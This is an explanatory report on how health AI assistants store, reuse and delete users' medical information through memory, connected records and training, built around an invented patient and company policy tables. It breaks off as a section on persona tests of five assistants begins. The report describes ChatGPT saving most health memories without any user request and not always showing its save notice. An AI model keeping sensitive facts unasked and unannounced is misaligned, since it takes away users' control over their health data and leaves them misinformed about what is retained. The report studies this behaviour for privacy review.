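# Privacy risks of persistent memory in health AI assistants: what is stored, who can access it, and the limits of de-identification

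## What a health assistant with memory is, and the terms needed to judge it

A health AI assistant is a program, built on a large language model, that answers questions about symptoms, medicines, test results and care in ordinary language. Some are consumer products, while hospitals and insurers run others for their patients. Liu and Liu (2026), in *Ethical Considerations in Personal Health Large Language Models*, cite OpenAI's figure that more than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness. Early chatbots kept nothing from one conversation to the next. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude now all have persistent memory, which is information about a user that the assistant keeps after a conversation ends and reuses later. Some assistants can also read connected records, which are data from a hospital portal, laboratory or phone health app that the assistant reaches through a link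 the user has approved.

A health assistant with memory usually has several copies of a user's data, in different places and under different rules. People who have to approve such a system tend to ask whether the company protects or deletes "the data", as though there were only one copy.

### One patient's year

Dana, an invented patient, is 52, drives a school bus in an American town of 20,000 people, and takes lithium for bipolar disorder. She uses a consumer assistant with memory switched on. Its provider handles her data under the rules that OpenAI publishes for ChatGPT, as they stood in late 2026. Some of these rules differ at other companies.

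In January Dana asks why her hands have started to shake, and mentions her age, her job and the lithium. The exchange goes into her conversation history. The assistant also writes a saved memory, a short statement such as "takes lithium", to a separate store. She did not ask it to do this, and its reply may give no sign that it has. In *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, Zaman and Hoque (2026) give a very similar fictional example, modelled on real chat logs, in which a user gives an age, an occupation and a cognitive symptom, gets a harmless-looking answer, and never learns that all three facts are now in memory. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) found health information in the saved memories of 35% of the 80 ChatGPT users they studied.

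In April she uploads a PDF of a blood test. The file can be stored in a library separate from the chat. The assistant repeats the lithium level and kidney values when it explains the results, so those are now in the conversation too. The PDF also has a header with her full name, date of birth and medical record number, none of which she would have thought to type.

In July, Dana links her hospital's portal, and the company copies the data the portal releases. According to OpenAI's help page *Health in ChatGPT*, synced data does not create memories directly, but conversations that use it can. When Dana asks how her kidney function has changed since last year, part of her hospital record enters the chat and may then be saved to memory.

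In October, Dana's brother learns that he has polycystic kidney disease, which often runs in families, and she asks whether lithium is now riskier for her. His diagnosis enters her conversation history and perhaps her memories. If she asks the assistant to note it, it also enters the family history in her health profile. Her brother has no account and hasn't agreed to any of this. OpenAI advises people to use a separate account or project for someone else's information, which is sensible but doesn't fit a question about both of them.

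### Six places where the data can persist

In December, Dana deletes the January chat because she wants the facts in it erased. Whether deleting it erases them depends on where they were stored. The right-hand column below is based on the help page on health and two other OpenAI pages, *Memory in ChatGPT* and *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*.

| Place | What it holds | What removes it, in ChatGPT |
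|---|---|---|
| Conversation history | The text of past chats | Deleting each chat |
| Saved memories or a synthesized profile | Short statements about the user, or a running summary that software compiles from many chats | Deleting the memory and also the chat it came from |
| Connected records | Copies of data from a portal, laboratory or health app | Disconnecting the source |
| Uploaded files | Documents and images as the user supplied them | Deleting the file itself as well as the chat |
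| Operational logs and backups | Copies for security, debugging and recovery | The passing of a retention period |
| Weights of a trained model | The numbers that training adjusts, possibly using people's chats | No delete button; a setting can keep chats out beforehand |

Dana's deletion therefore removes the words she typed but leaves "takes lithium" in place. If she disconnects the hospital, the synced copy is deleted within 30 days, but every value the assistant has already quoted to her remains in her chats.

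The last two rows are the only ones a user cannot inspect. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days, and in workspaces run by organisations, it may keep backups of a deleted library file for up to 30 more days. Unlike the other five, weights contain no separate record for Dana, but a trained model can sometimes reproduce particular records from its training data, which researchers call memorization. Under OpenAI's *Health Privacy Notice* (2026), the company does not train its foundation models on synced records, but it may train on conversations that refer to them, depending on the user's settings.

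### How memory works

A language model computes each reply from the prompt, which is the text it is given. Conversations do not change the model, so it retains nothing from them after they end. Memory is software around the model that saves pieces of text and adds them to later prompts in four steps: extraction, storage, retrieval and insertion.

Extraction means a model reads the conversation and writes down what seems worth keeping. CareCall, a chatbot that phones socially isolated people in South Korea once a week, did this after every call for five topics: health, meals, sleep, pets and places visited. In *Understanding the Impact of Long-Term Memory on Self-Disclosure*, Jo, Jeong and colleagues (2024) report that it also deleted notes that were no longer true, such as one about clinic visits for leg pain after the user said the treatment had finished.

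*Multicall Memory in an AI Care Agent for Chronic Care Management*, by Sanz Ausin, Chaurasia and colleagues, describes a longer chain used by Hippocratic AI, a company whose software talks by phone with chronically ill patients. One model goes over the transcript several times with different instructions. It revises existing memories, deletes outdated ones, writes new ones, and then discards anything controversial or privacy-sensitive. This last step removes passwords, social security numbers and political opinions, but keeps medical history because the service depends on it. Since a product that "filters sensitive content" may still store medical history, buyers should ask what its filter removes.

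Storage can be as simple as a list of sentences, or much more complex. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *PIA*, describe the memory of a working consumer health assistant that stores each turn of a conversation both as a typed record, with fields for drug, dose and date, and as separate facts with links between them. A background process then uses this material to answer seven fixed questions (who the user is, what physical state they are in, what medical constraints they have, and so on) and stores the answers as a profile. Dana's lithium could appear in all three forms, and deleting it would mean removing it from each.

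ChatGPT has moved the same way. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a change from saved memories in 2024, which mostly needed a cue such as "remember this", to a background process that synthesizes what OpenAI considers relevant from many chats. Users can delete a saved memory by removing one line from a list, but a memory synthesized from forty conversations has no single source to delete. OpenAI also states that the summary it shows users is incomplete.

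Retrieval selects which stored memories to give the model. Hippocratic AI's system supplies every stored memory about the patient on every call, and the model picks what to mention. Yoon and colleagues first check whether the request needs memory at all. If someone names a drug that is not in the store, their software returns nothing instead of the nearest match. ChatGPT looks for context when it seems likely to improve the answer.

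Insertion places the retrieved text in the prompt beside the new question. The model can then use it in anything it produces, such as a reply, a message to a connected app or a web search query. Most technical privacy work on memory is about controlling what reaches the prompt.

### What people gain from it

Illness lasts longer than one conversation, so an assistant that forgets earlier conversations is tiresome and occasionally hurtful. One man had told the assistant CareCall in earlier calls about his hospital stay for diabetes. When he later mentioned that he was going to the doctor, the version without memory asked if everything was all right, and he paused before saying he needed insulin.

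Jo and colleagues compared the versions with and without memory using 1,252 call logs from 147 people, and interviewed nine users. They counted 342 detailed statements about health problems in 576 calls with memory (59 per hundred calls) and 182 in 676 calls without it (27 per hundred). Within the memory group, each additional reference the chatbot made to an earlier call was associated with 7.7% more detailed disclosure. One man complained in his fourth call that he was talking to an answering machine, but by the ninth he was mentioning his psychiatric medication. The local officials who monitored the recordings could use such information, but it is also the kind that people most want to control. The chatbot's memory probably helped to elicit it as well as store it.

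The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Participants were assigned to memory by municipality rather than at random, and the researchers dropped 27 people from the memory group because the chatbot never referred back to anything they had said. Those 27 were quite possibly the people who had told it least. If so, the 66 who remained were more talkative than the full group, and the gap of 59 to 27 overstates the effect.

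Newer evidence is more mixed. Sanz Ausin and colleagues analysed 4,415 calls with 4,189 patients, whose average age was 72. Each memory the software used was associated with 2.47 more minutes of conversation, but the researchers found no significant link with satisfaction. Only 250 calls used any memory, since most patients had just one call, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect on satisfaction. The association with call length may also arise because longer calls leave more time to bring up memories. The researchers argue against this explanation by reporting that, among calls that used memory, each extra memory was associated with 1.83 more minutes. However, this is weak evidence because the confidence interval they print for that figure, 3.14 to 5.73, does not contain it. Most of the researchers work for Hippocratic AI, which funded the study.

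An assistant that remembers a person's history can still give poorly timed advice. In *Remembering Is Not Enough*, Min, Chandra and colleagues (2026) simulated 14,256 relationships between an assistant with memory and personas built from the donated chat histories of 22 people. Most simulations included a mental health crisis halfway through. After the crisis, the assistant's advice matched the persona's readiness less well than in comparable periods without a crisis, largely because it came too early. The assistant also often left out follow-up that clinicians would expect. Every simulation had memory, so the experiment does not show whether memory itself did harm.

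*A Framework for Longitudinal Health AI Agents* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that stored chats do not amount to continuity of care unless the system also tracks goals, unresolved problems and who is responsible for what. The proposed remedy creates a privacy risk because the assistant would store its own hypotheses about the patient alongside what the patient said. A guess that Dana has stopped taking her lithium would be on file whether or not it was true.

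### Identifiers, PHI and de-identification

A direct identifier is a detail that identifies one person by itself, such as a name, a phone number or a medical record number. Dana's PDF has at least two in its header. Direct identifiers are the easiest identifying details to define, and the easiest to find in a form with labelled fields. They are harder to find in a chat, where they can appear in any message, such as a complaint about a receptionist.

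A quasi-identifier is a detail, such as birth year, postcode area, occupation or a rare diagnosis, that identifies a person only in combination with others. As a hypothetical example, if Dana's town has 20,000 people, half of them women, and ages are spread evenly over 80 years, about 125 women share her birth year. If one in a hundred of those women takes lithium, only one or two match both details, even without the detail about the school bus. People supply such details because age and occupation help to interpret a symptom, and Zaman and Hoque give them their own category of health disclosure. Memory increases the risk of identification by collecting in one place what a person mentioned over a year.

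Protected health information (PHI) is a legal category that depends on who holds the data. The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), the US federal law on how health care organisations use, disclose and protect patient information, binds only covered entities (health care providers, insurers and clearinghouses) and the business associates that handle data for them. PHI is identifiable health information that one of these organisations holds. Dana's blood test is PHI in the hospital's system, but the same PDF in her consumer assistant generally is not. OpenAI does not offer a business associate agreement, the contract that would bind it to HIPAA's duties, for Health in ChatGPT, though it sells other versions for clinical use. In Axios' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate* (2026), Andrew Crawford of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group,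 noted that each company therefore sets its own rules for such data, although some state laws now cover part of it.

De-identification means removing or altering details so that the data no longer readily identifies anyone. Re-identification means linking the data back to the person. Sanz Ausin and colleagues used Safe Harbor, the HIPAA method that removes 18 listed kinds of identifier, and on that basis studied thousands of patients' calls without individual consent or an ethics board review. Whether data counts as de-identified can also affect whether it is deleted. OpenAI commits to erasing a deleted chat within 30 days unless, among other exceptions, it has already de-identified the chat and separated it from the account. If Dana's January chat falls under that exception, her privacy depends on how well OpenAI removed details that could identify her, such as her age (52), her job as a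 bus driver and her use of lithium.

### Contextual integrity

These terms don't determine whether a particular use of Dana's data is acceptable. To judge that, many privacy researchers use contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's view that privacy depends on whether information flows according to the norms of the setting in which a person shared it. Judging a flow requires stating whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and on what terms it is shared. Dana tells her psychiatrist about her tremor, and the psychiatrist tells the pharmacist in confidence to adjust a prescription. This follows the norms of medicine. Passing the same information to the school district that employs her would break those norms even if half her friends already know about the tremor, because information doesn't have to be secret for sharing it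 to violate privacy.

This idea is harder to apply to a general assistant because people use one account in many settings. Suppose that in May Dana asks for help with a job application, and the assistant's memory adds "takes lithium" to the prompt. If that affects what the letter says, a medical fact has reached an employer. But OpenAI gives the example of an allergy guiding a restaurant search, which most people would welcome. Both cases use a health fact outside a health conversation, so a rule based only on the type of data will get one of them wrong.

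The weak point of the approach is its reliance on norms, because norms for confiding in a chatbot have barely formed. Zaman and Hoque argue that most users expect a disclosure to stay inside the chat where they made it. That expectation may shift as memory becomes familiar, and it does not by itself establish what companies owe people. Contextual integrity is better at showing that a fact has changed settings than at deciding which new settings are fair. It does seem to give an answer in the case of Dana's brother. He told his sister about his kidneys as a family matter, and his diagnosis is now in a company's database under her name, where he cannot see or delete it.

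## Listing what the assistant keeps, from the companies' own documents

Companies publish a fair amount about what their health assistants store, how long they keep it and how they use it. But they scatter this information across privacy notices, help pages, release notes and launch announcements, written at different times and sometimes about different versions of the product. Someone who has to approve an assistant can collect these statements in one inventory, with a date for each. The inventory records what a company has committed to, so someone still has to test whether the software behaves that way.

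### How to make the inventory

A list of what an assistant keeps needs to specify the exact product, plan, country and date, because different rules can apply within one brand or even one account. People who tried OpenAI's earlier health feature still have their old health chats and files in a "Health Project", and memories from that project cannot personalise their other chats. Their activity in the newer Health tab follows different rules, as OpenAI explains on its help page.

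The next step is to collect the documents and save a dated copy of each. OpenAI overwrites its help page when the rules change, and the page shows only how long ago it was updated, such as "Updated: 22 hours ago". Someone who opens a saved copy a month later can't work out when the page was updated unless the copy is dated. OpenAI's health privacy notice has a fixed date.

When two documents conflict, it matters which one governs. Anthropic, the company behind Claude, states that its *Consumer Health Data Privacy Policy* overrides its general privacy policy where it applies, and describes it as relevant to residents of Washington and of states with similar laws. OpenAI describes its health notice only as a supplement to its general policy. A dated privacy notice is generally better evidence than a help page, and a help page is better than a launch announcement. News reports are mostly useful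 for working out when something changed.

The next step is to list the kinds of data. The easiest way is to follow one patient and record what she types, uploads and connects, and what the software writes after reading all of that. Connecting records can itself create data. Claude users can link their medical records through HealthEx, a startup that gathers a patient's records from many providers. To do so, they verify their identity with biometrics and a government-issued ID, according to HLTH's *HealthEx and Anthropic Partner to Bring Personal Health Records Directly to Claude* (2026), a summary from a company that runs health conferences. The identity document needs its own row in the list, because someone who only wanted help with a cholesterol result has also handed that over.

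For each kind of data, answer seven questions:

1. Where does it come from?
2. Who stores it, and where?
3. Can it create memories?
4. How long does the company keep it?
5. What may the assistant do with it if the user never changes a setting?
6. May the company use it for training or advertising?
7. What does each delete or disconnect button remove?

It helps to copy the company's exact words before paraphrasing them, because small qualifiers matter. In *What is ChatGPT Health?*, a help page from the first half of 2026, OpenAI said several times that it did not train its foundation models on users' health chats, but its answer to a question about HIPAA added the qualifier "by default". Where a company gives no answer, "not stated" is clearer than an empty cell, which readers can easily mistake for a "no".

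### Connected records

The tables below cover three consumer products, all limited to the United States. The ChatGPT entries reflect OpenAI's help page and health privacy notice in late November 2026. Copilot Health is a section of Microsoft's Copilot assistant, in preview for adults who subscribe to Microsoft 365. Its entries come mainly from Microsoft's *About Copilot Health* as it stood in June 2026, with some detail from the launch post, *Introducing Copilot Health* (Gross, Hames and colleagues, 2026). The Claude entries come mainly from Anthropic's undated health data policy and its January 2026 announcement of health connectors for paying subscribers. Because the Copilot and Claude sources are older or undated, those entries are the ones to recheck first.

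| Connected records | Health in ChatGPT | Copilot Health | Claude's health connectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Provider portals, One Medical, Function Health, Apple Health, Android's Health Connect | Provider records through HealthEx, wearables, Function lab results | HealthEx, Function, Apple Health, Health Connect |
| Storage | A synced copy on OpenAI's systems | Microsoft says it reads the data without storing it | Claude fetches portions as needed; storage not stated |
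| Can create memories | Not directly, but conversations that use the data can | Details the user asks to save go into a Health Profile | HealthEx data stays out of long-term memory, according to HLTH; other sources not stated |
| Retention | No limit stated while connected | None, if Microsoft stores nothing | Not stated |
| Default permission | "Allow low-risk actions", which permits use without asking each time | User chooses to connect; no prompt for each use described | User opts in and chooses what to share |
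| Training | No | No | No |
| Advertising | No | No | Not stated |
| What disconnecting removes | The synced copy, within 30 days; chats stay | Microsoft's access; past conversations stay | Claude's access; effect on past chats not stated |

The memory entry for Claude has weaker support than the others. Anthropic did not mention memory in its January announcement. The statement that connected data stays out of Claude's long-term memory comes from HLTH's summary and concerns only HealthEx, not Function, Apple Health or Health Connect. It also does not establish whether Claude can form a memory from a conversation in which it has quoted a HealthEx record, as ChatGPT can with synced records.

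How much data reaches Claude depends on the question. Anthropic's product lead, Amol Avasare, told Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic unveils Claude for Healthcare, expands life science features*, that Claude requests only the categories likely to be relevant, such as medications or recent laboratory reports, and can ask the user before looking further back. This is a good design, but Anthropic does not fully control it. Anthropic lists nine HealthEx tools in its connector directory. Some are narrow, such as the one that fetches allergies, but others fetch health records in general or search all the data. Anthropic warns there that it does not control which tools a developer offers and cannot verify that they won't change. The amount of data a question pulls in could therefore grow without any change to Anthropic's documents.

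Microsoft's June statement that it does not store connected records seems to conflict with its earlier launch post, in which Gross and colleagues promised to combine records, wearable data and test results in "a comprehensive profile". Both can be true if Copilot fetches the records afresh each time, and the June statement is more specific. But if Microsoft keeps no copy, the reviewer should ask whether HealthEx does.

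Earlier in the year, OpenAI told ChatGPT users that disconnecting their medical records would delete them from b.well, the partner that supplied the connection. On its current help page, OpenAI promises deletion only from its own systems and does not mention b.well. An inventory should have a separate row for any intermediary, such as b.well, even if most of its cells are marked "not stated" at first.

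OpenAI offers four permission levels for ChatGPT: always ask, allow read actions, allow low-risk actions (the default), and allow all actions, which it marks as an elevated risk. Under the default, ChatGPT can use a lab result in an answer without asking. If it is about to do something in another connected app that could disclose health information, such as sending a training plan to a running partner, further safeguards check that the action matches the request, and ChatGPT may ask for confirmation for some sensitive actions. "Low-risk" refers to the action, not the data, so Dana's psychiatric medication is as available to ChatGPT as her step count unless she has left it out of what she connects.

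### Conversations, memories and profiles

A user who connects nothing still leaves conversations behind, together with whatever the software writes from them.

| Conversations and what comes from them | Health in ChatGPT | Copilot Health | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Typed messages, uploads, and answers that quote records | Typed messages, answers, and an optional one-time review of older Copilot chats | Typed messages, and answers that draw on connected data |
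| Storage | Chat history, memories, and a health profile of conditions, medications and family history | Conversation history and a Health Profile, kept apart from the rest of Copilot | Not stated in the health policy |
| Can create memories | Yes, when memory is on | Yes, in the Health Profile, unless the user turns memory off | Not stated |
| Retention | Chats stay until the user deletes them | 18 months by default for conversations; no period stated for the profile | No period in the health policy |
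| Default use | Memories can personalise any chat | Copilot Health only | Not stated |
| Training | Depends on the user's setting | No | Anthropic said no in January; its policy allows aggregated use to improve services |
| Advertising | Not stated for conversations | No | Not stated |
| What deletion removes | Each chat, memory or profile entry separately | Single items, or everything through "Delete my health data" | Users can submit a deletion request or use the privacy settings |

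Copilot Health's 18-month retention period applies to what Microsoft calls "health conversation activity". If Dana asked it to save her lithium prescription to her Health Profile, her January conversation would expire in July of the following year, but Microsoft gives no expiry date for the profile entry. Microsoft also promises not to use deleted information to personalise later answers, but that promise doesn't cover whether the information is erased. It does promise deletion through its "Delete my health data" button, though without a deadline like OpenAI's 30 days.

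Anthropic's two statements about Claude are compatible but cover different things. In January it said that it does not train models on users' health data. Its policy allows it to use consumer health data "in an aggregated form" to develop, test and improve its services. Counting how many people ask about migraines would fit that description without any training. It is much less clear whether evaluating a new model on health conversations would fit too, and a reviewer should ask for examples. Because Anthropic made the January statement while describing the connectors, it is also unclear whether "health data" includes a symptom that someone types into an ordinary chat.

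Some ChatGPT controls do less than their names suggest. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, since 27 August users can start a temporary chat that draws on their existing memories and plugins (connections to outside data, including Health). The chat creates no new memories, but if the user saves it, it becomes a regular chat and follows the account's memory and training settings. Since 20 October users can also lock a chat, which hides it from the history and from search until they enter a PIN or unlock it through their device. Locking does not change how long OpenAI keeps the chat or whether OpenAI may use it for training. An inventory should list such controls by what they change, because a user who locks a chat about bipolar disorder could easily believe that locking does more than hide it.

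### How OpenAI's terms changed in 2026

A list of what an assistant keeps quickly goes out of date. OpenAI, for example, changed the rules for connected health data in Health in ChatGPT three times in under a year.

| Date in 2026 | Where ChatGPT could use connected data | Permission for each use, by default | Training on conversations that use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 January | Inside a separate Health space | Automatic inside that space | Excluded |
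| 23 July | In any chat | ChatGPT asked first | Excluded, whatever the user's setting |
| 14 September | In any chat | No prompt for ordinary use, on new connections | Excluded, whatever the user's setting |
| 19 November | In any chat | No prompt for ordinary use | Depends on the user's setting |

OpenAI opened the January version to a small group of early users. The company said in *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) that context from ordinary chats could enter the Health space, but that health information and memories would never flow back out. Under that design, a memory about lithium that Dana created inside Health could not have reached the job application she wrote elsewhere.

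OpenAI dropped the separation when it launched the feature to US users in July. The company explained in *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) that people with access had held more than 70% of their health-related conversations outside the dedicated space, and that moving to a separate space "added an unnecessary step".

The figure shows that most health questions came up outside the separate space. It is weaker evidence that people wanted their medical records available outside it, since someone might ask about a rash in an ordinary chat but deliberately keep questions about HIV medication in the separate space. The figure comes from early testers, and OpenAI did not break it down by how sensitive the questions were.

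The July terms extended protection from training to any chat in ChatGPT once it used connected data, but they reduced protection for chats in the Health section that didn't. In January, every conversation in the Health space had been exempt from training, including those that used no records. From July, a conversation without connected data followed the user's general training setting, so a person who only described a tremor in the new Health tab had less protection than before.

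In September OpenAI stopped asking permission by default. New Health connections now follow the user's general plugin setting, which is "Allow low-risk actions" unless the user has changed it. OpenAI explained in its release notes that more than 70% of Health users had already chosen to let ChatGPT use their connected data without asking each time. The July figure counted conversations rather than users.

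That is a reasonable but incomplete justification for the default. Some of those users may have chosen "always allow" mainly to stop the interruptions. Up to 30% had not chosen it, and new users like them now have to find the setting themselves. The September change applied only to new connections, but OpenAI's help page now describes the default without that limit, so someone who connected in July, as Dana did, has reason to check her setting.

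The November change concerned training. On 3 November, OpenAI still promised on its help page that it would not train on conversations using connected data, whatever setting the user had chosen. The current health privacy notice, dated 19 November, leaves this to the user's settings and treats content derived from the data the same way. *ChatGPT Health Comes to Android* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI updated the notice alongside an expansion to Android, the desktop app and "dots", which are agents that keep working between conversations. OpenAI's stated reason is "to help make ChatGPT a more capable health assistant". Training on real conversations about real records probably would help with that, but OpenAI has not published evidence of how much.

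The effect depends on a setting called "Improve the model for everyone". *Is ChatGPT Safe?* (Carter, 2026) and *ChatGPT Trains on Your Chats by Default* (The AI Downside, 2026) both report that it is on by default for personal plans. So a person who connected her records in August and never opened her settings went from excluded to included. The AI Downside adds that opting out does not affect data OpenAI has already used, and that some users complained on forums in September that the setting had turned back on after an app update or a change of plan. OpenAI says it respects opt-outs. The complaints are weak evidence of a fault, but the setting takes only a few seconds to check.

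OpenAI does not state in the notice whether the new rule applies to conversations held between July and November. When Dana asked about her kidney function in July, OpenAI's promise covered that chat, but she cannot tell from the current documents whether it still does.

OpenAI has also narrowed its promise not to target ads. The promise used to cover both connected data and conversations that use it, but now covers only the synced data. This is not evidence that OpenAI now targets ads using such conversations. However, the health notice and help page no longer rule it out, so a reviewer should ask OpenAI directly.

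OpenAI can update its terms at any time, as the news site Startup Fortune pointed out in a July article excerpted in EPIC's *OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health and quietly moved your medical records outside HIPAA* (2026). OpenAI writes in the health notice that it "may" give extra notice of material changes, for example by email. Rechecking the documents on a schedule and after every product launch is safer than waiting for an email.

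### Where inventories go wrong

Perhaps the easiest mistake is to treat an old announcement as current policy, because announcements stay online. OpenAI's January announcement now has a banner that sends readers to newer pages, but the original text remains below it. A reviewer who copied that text into a table today would get storage, memory and training wrong. The July announcement is more likely to mislead because it describes the current product under its current name. It promises a permission prompt by default and exclusion from training regardless of the setting, and neither promise still holds.

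A company that says data is "not used for training" may still store it for years. Microsoft does not train on Copilot Health conversations but keeps them for 18 months. OpenAI's January version also came with a promise not to train, and it stored chats, files and memories. Stored data can leak or become subject to a court order, whether or not anyone trains on it. Training and storage therefore need separate rows, even when a company covers both in one sentence.

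The most damaging omission from such a list is probably derived data, meaning whatever the software writes after reading other data. Copilot Health, for example, generates "insights", which are cards on the user's home page about topics such as sleep trends. Microsoft says it does not store the wearable data behind these cards, but it does not say how long it keeps the cards or what happens to a card about poor sleep when the user disconnects their watch.

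When a user connects a hospital to ChatGPT, they can confirm conditions and medications from the synced record, and ChatGPT keeps these in their health profile as current context. If they confirm "bipolar disorder" and later disconnect the hospital, OpenAI promises to delete the data it synced from that hospital, but it does not say whether it also deletes the confirmed entry.

The inventory can capture derived data if whoever compiles it asks what the software can write after reading the data in each row, adds a row for every answer, and does the same for the new rows. Dana's kidney result needs rows for the synced copy, the chat that quotes it and any memory saved from that chat. ChatGPT may also send her a proactive update about a trend in her results. That update needs its own row, with "not stated" in any field OpenAI's documents don't cover.

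## Testing what is really kept, shown to the user and deleted

An inventory lists what a company promises, and outsiders can check those promises in two ways. They can collect chat histories donated by real users, or they can open new accounts, enter facts about invented people and see what the assistant returns.

Donated histories show what people tell an assistant in real use, what it stores about them, and how common each kind of information is. But researchers see only what the company includes in the file users can download, and they can't tell if part of the memory is missing. The file also shows little about deletion, because it doesn't reveal whether the assistant can still use something the user removed.

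Researchers who test an assistant with an invented persona know every fact in advance. They can check whether the memory page shows each fact, whether the assistant can repeat it, and whether the assistant can still repeat it after deletion. They can also give the same facts to competing products. However, a persona who mentions 83 personal details in about 13 chats is not a typical user, so these tests don't measure how much health information an assistant stores about an ordinary person.

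### What ChatGPT saved about 766 people

Zaman and Hoque studied 179,057 ChatGPT conversations that 1,057 people in India, Nigeria, Pakistan and Brazil donated in February 2026. The donors came through Clickworker, a site for paid online tasks. Two thirds were men and only nine were 55 or older, so the people with the longest medical histories are mostly missing.

The researchers ran an open language model, Llama 3.3, on their own computers. It sorted health disclosures into seven categories and gave every conversation a privacy risk score from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme). It classified 21.31% of conversations as containing personal health information. The true share could be lower, because the researchers instructed the model to treat any symptom, drug or lab result as the user's own unless the user said otherwise. For example, a nursing student's question about lithium would count as personal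 health information. Two reviewers judged the model right in 94% of 200 sampled cases, but they read its explanation alongside each label, which may have made them more likely to agree.

The same files contained 7,051 saved memories from 766 of the donors. The other donors may have turned memory off. The model placed 2,899 of the memories (41.11%) in a health category, nearly twice the share for conversations.

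The 41% figure is probably much too high. Of the 2,899 memories included in it, 1,805 were in a category for details such as age, sex and occupation. Without them, 1,094 remain, or 15.5% of all memories. The same model gave 5,760 memories the "no risk" score, which it was instructed to use only for text with no personal health information. By that measure, at most 1,291 memories, or 18.3%, concern someone's health.

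A narrower definition of health information gives a much smaller figure. Dash and colleagues studied 2,050 memories from 80 donors, most of whom lived in Europe and the United States, and looked for the special categories of data that European privacy law protects most strongly. They found such data in 7% of the memories, and 61% of those concerned health, or about 4% of the total. The two studies had different donors and definitions, so the 4% and 18% figures can both be correct. Any percentage quoted for health information in memory should therefore come with the definition used.

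### Who asked for the memories

Zaman and Hoque found that 95.36% of the memories ChatGPT saved came right after a message with no request to save anything. Dash and colleagues had earlier reported a figure of 96%, finding that users had requested only 84 of the 2,050 memories in their study.

Both teams searched for words such as "remember" and "store". Zaman and Hoque added phrases in Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu, and allowed for misspellings. This kind of search misses requests that are worded differently, such as "keep in mind that I can't have penicillin". Because both teams used it, their agreement does not rule out a shared error. However, only a very large error would change the conclusion. If Zaman and Hoque's search found only one request in four, users would have asked for 18.6% of the memories (4 × 4.64%), and ChatGPT would still have saved more than 80% unasked.

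These results conflict with some of OpenAI's documentation. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* defines saved memories as details the user has explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember. The company's main memory page is more accurate because it also includes details that ChatGPT saves as useful context. On another help page, OpenAI says it trains ChatGPT not to remember health details unless the user explicitly asks.

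Zaman and Hoque don't report how many of the 1,094 health memories followed a request. Requests preceded about 327 memories of all kinds, so at least about 767 of the health memories had no detected request behind them. The training may well reduce how often ChatGPT saves health details, but a reviewer can't assume it prevents ChatGPT from saving them without a request.

OpenAI says that ChatGPT shows users a notice when it saves a memory. When Zaman and Hoque tested this, the notice did not always appear.

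### Does memory make the risk worse?

Zaman and Hoque conclude that memory increases the risk of re-identification because it records passing symptoms as permanent traits. Their figures give limited support for this conclusion. Most of the percentages below are calculated from their published counts.

| Measure | Conversations | Saved memories |
|---|---|---|
| High or extreme risk score | 3.62% | 3.63% |
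| Any score above "no risk" | 21.1% | 18.3% |
| Stigmatized conditions, as a share of health disclosures | 8.13% | 4.66% |
| Stigmatized conditions, as a share of everything | 1.7% | 1.9% |
| Symptoms, as a share of everything | 3.4% | 1.8% |
| Direct clinical identifiers, as a share of everything | 0.35% | 0.96% |

The high-risk share is almost exactly the same in memory as in conversations, which suggests that ChatGPT doesn't selectively keep the most dangerous details. Stigmatized conditions, such as HIV, mental illness and drug use, make up a smaller share of health disclosures in memory, partly because the health total there includes so many ages and occupations. As a share of all disclosures, they are about equally common in both. Symptoms are only about half as common in memory, so ChatGPT probably doesn't routinely turn them into lasting traits.

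Direct clinical identifiers, such as medical record numbers, are the exception, with a share nearly three times as high in memories as in conversations. But this result rests on 68 memories, and it is hard to interpret because software replaced names, places and phone numbers with placeholders before the analysis. The identifiers in the table are therefore ones that the software missed or that the model inferred from the surrounding words. If the software worked less well on short memories than on full conversations, that alone could produce the difference. The original text also probably contained more identifiers than either column shows, since some had already been removed.

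A better argument for Zaman and Hoque's conclusion is that memories can identify someone in combination, as with Dana's age, job and lithium. Their method doesn't test this because they scored each memory separately. The 766 donors had about nine memories each on average, so a direct test would compare how many people match a user's whole set of memories with how many match nine random facts from the same user's chats. The study's example memories can't be used for this test because the researchers had a model replace the identifying details before publication.

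### ChatGPT's "dreaming" memory

All of these results concern an older design, the list of saved memories that ChatGPT has had since April 2024. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that synthesizes memories from many chats. The two worked side by side for about a year. The files that people donated in February 2026 contained only the list, so they already lacked part of what ChatGPT could draw on.

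In June 2026 OpenAI launched a version of dreaming meant to work without the list. Paying users in the United States got it first, and free accounts were to follow within weeks. According to Zaman and Hoque, the list was no longer the default by September, although users could switch back to it. They also report that the file users can download from OpenAI no longer appears to include memory entries, and that they found no memory field in their own exports from Claude or Gemini. Unless OpenAI's file includes memory entries again, nobody can repeat their study on the current system, and invented personas are the main way left for outsiders to examine it.

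Dreaming makes such tests harder because the memory changes by itself. In OpenAI's example, "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip is over. A note that Dana is starting lithium could become one that she has taken it since spring, so a tester has to count reworded facts as matches. A fact may also disappear because it is no longer rated as relevant, and a tester could easily mistake this for successful deletion.

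Several controls affect what ChatGPT mentions without deleting anything. OpenAI says on its memory page that "Don't mention this again" reduces later references to a fact but leaves the source in place. Turning memory off also leaves past chats in place, and ChatGPT can form new memories from them if the user turns it back on.

According to OpenAI's launch post, the company evaluates dreaming by checking whether ChatGPT recalls useful facts, follows preferences and keeps up with the passage of time. None of these evaluations covers whether ChatGPT stops using a fact after the user deletes it.

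### What five assistants stored and showed

In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) ran the persona test on five products in June and July 2026: ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and the companion chatbot Replika. They used free accounts and the general versions of these assistants, not the health sections that OpenAI and Microsoft offer.

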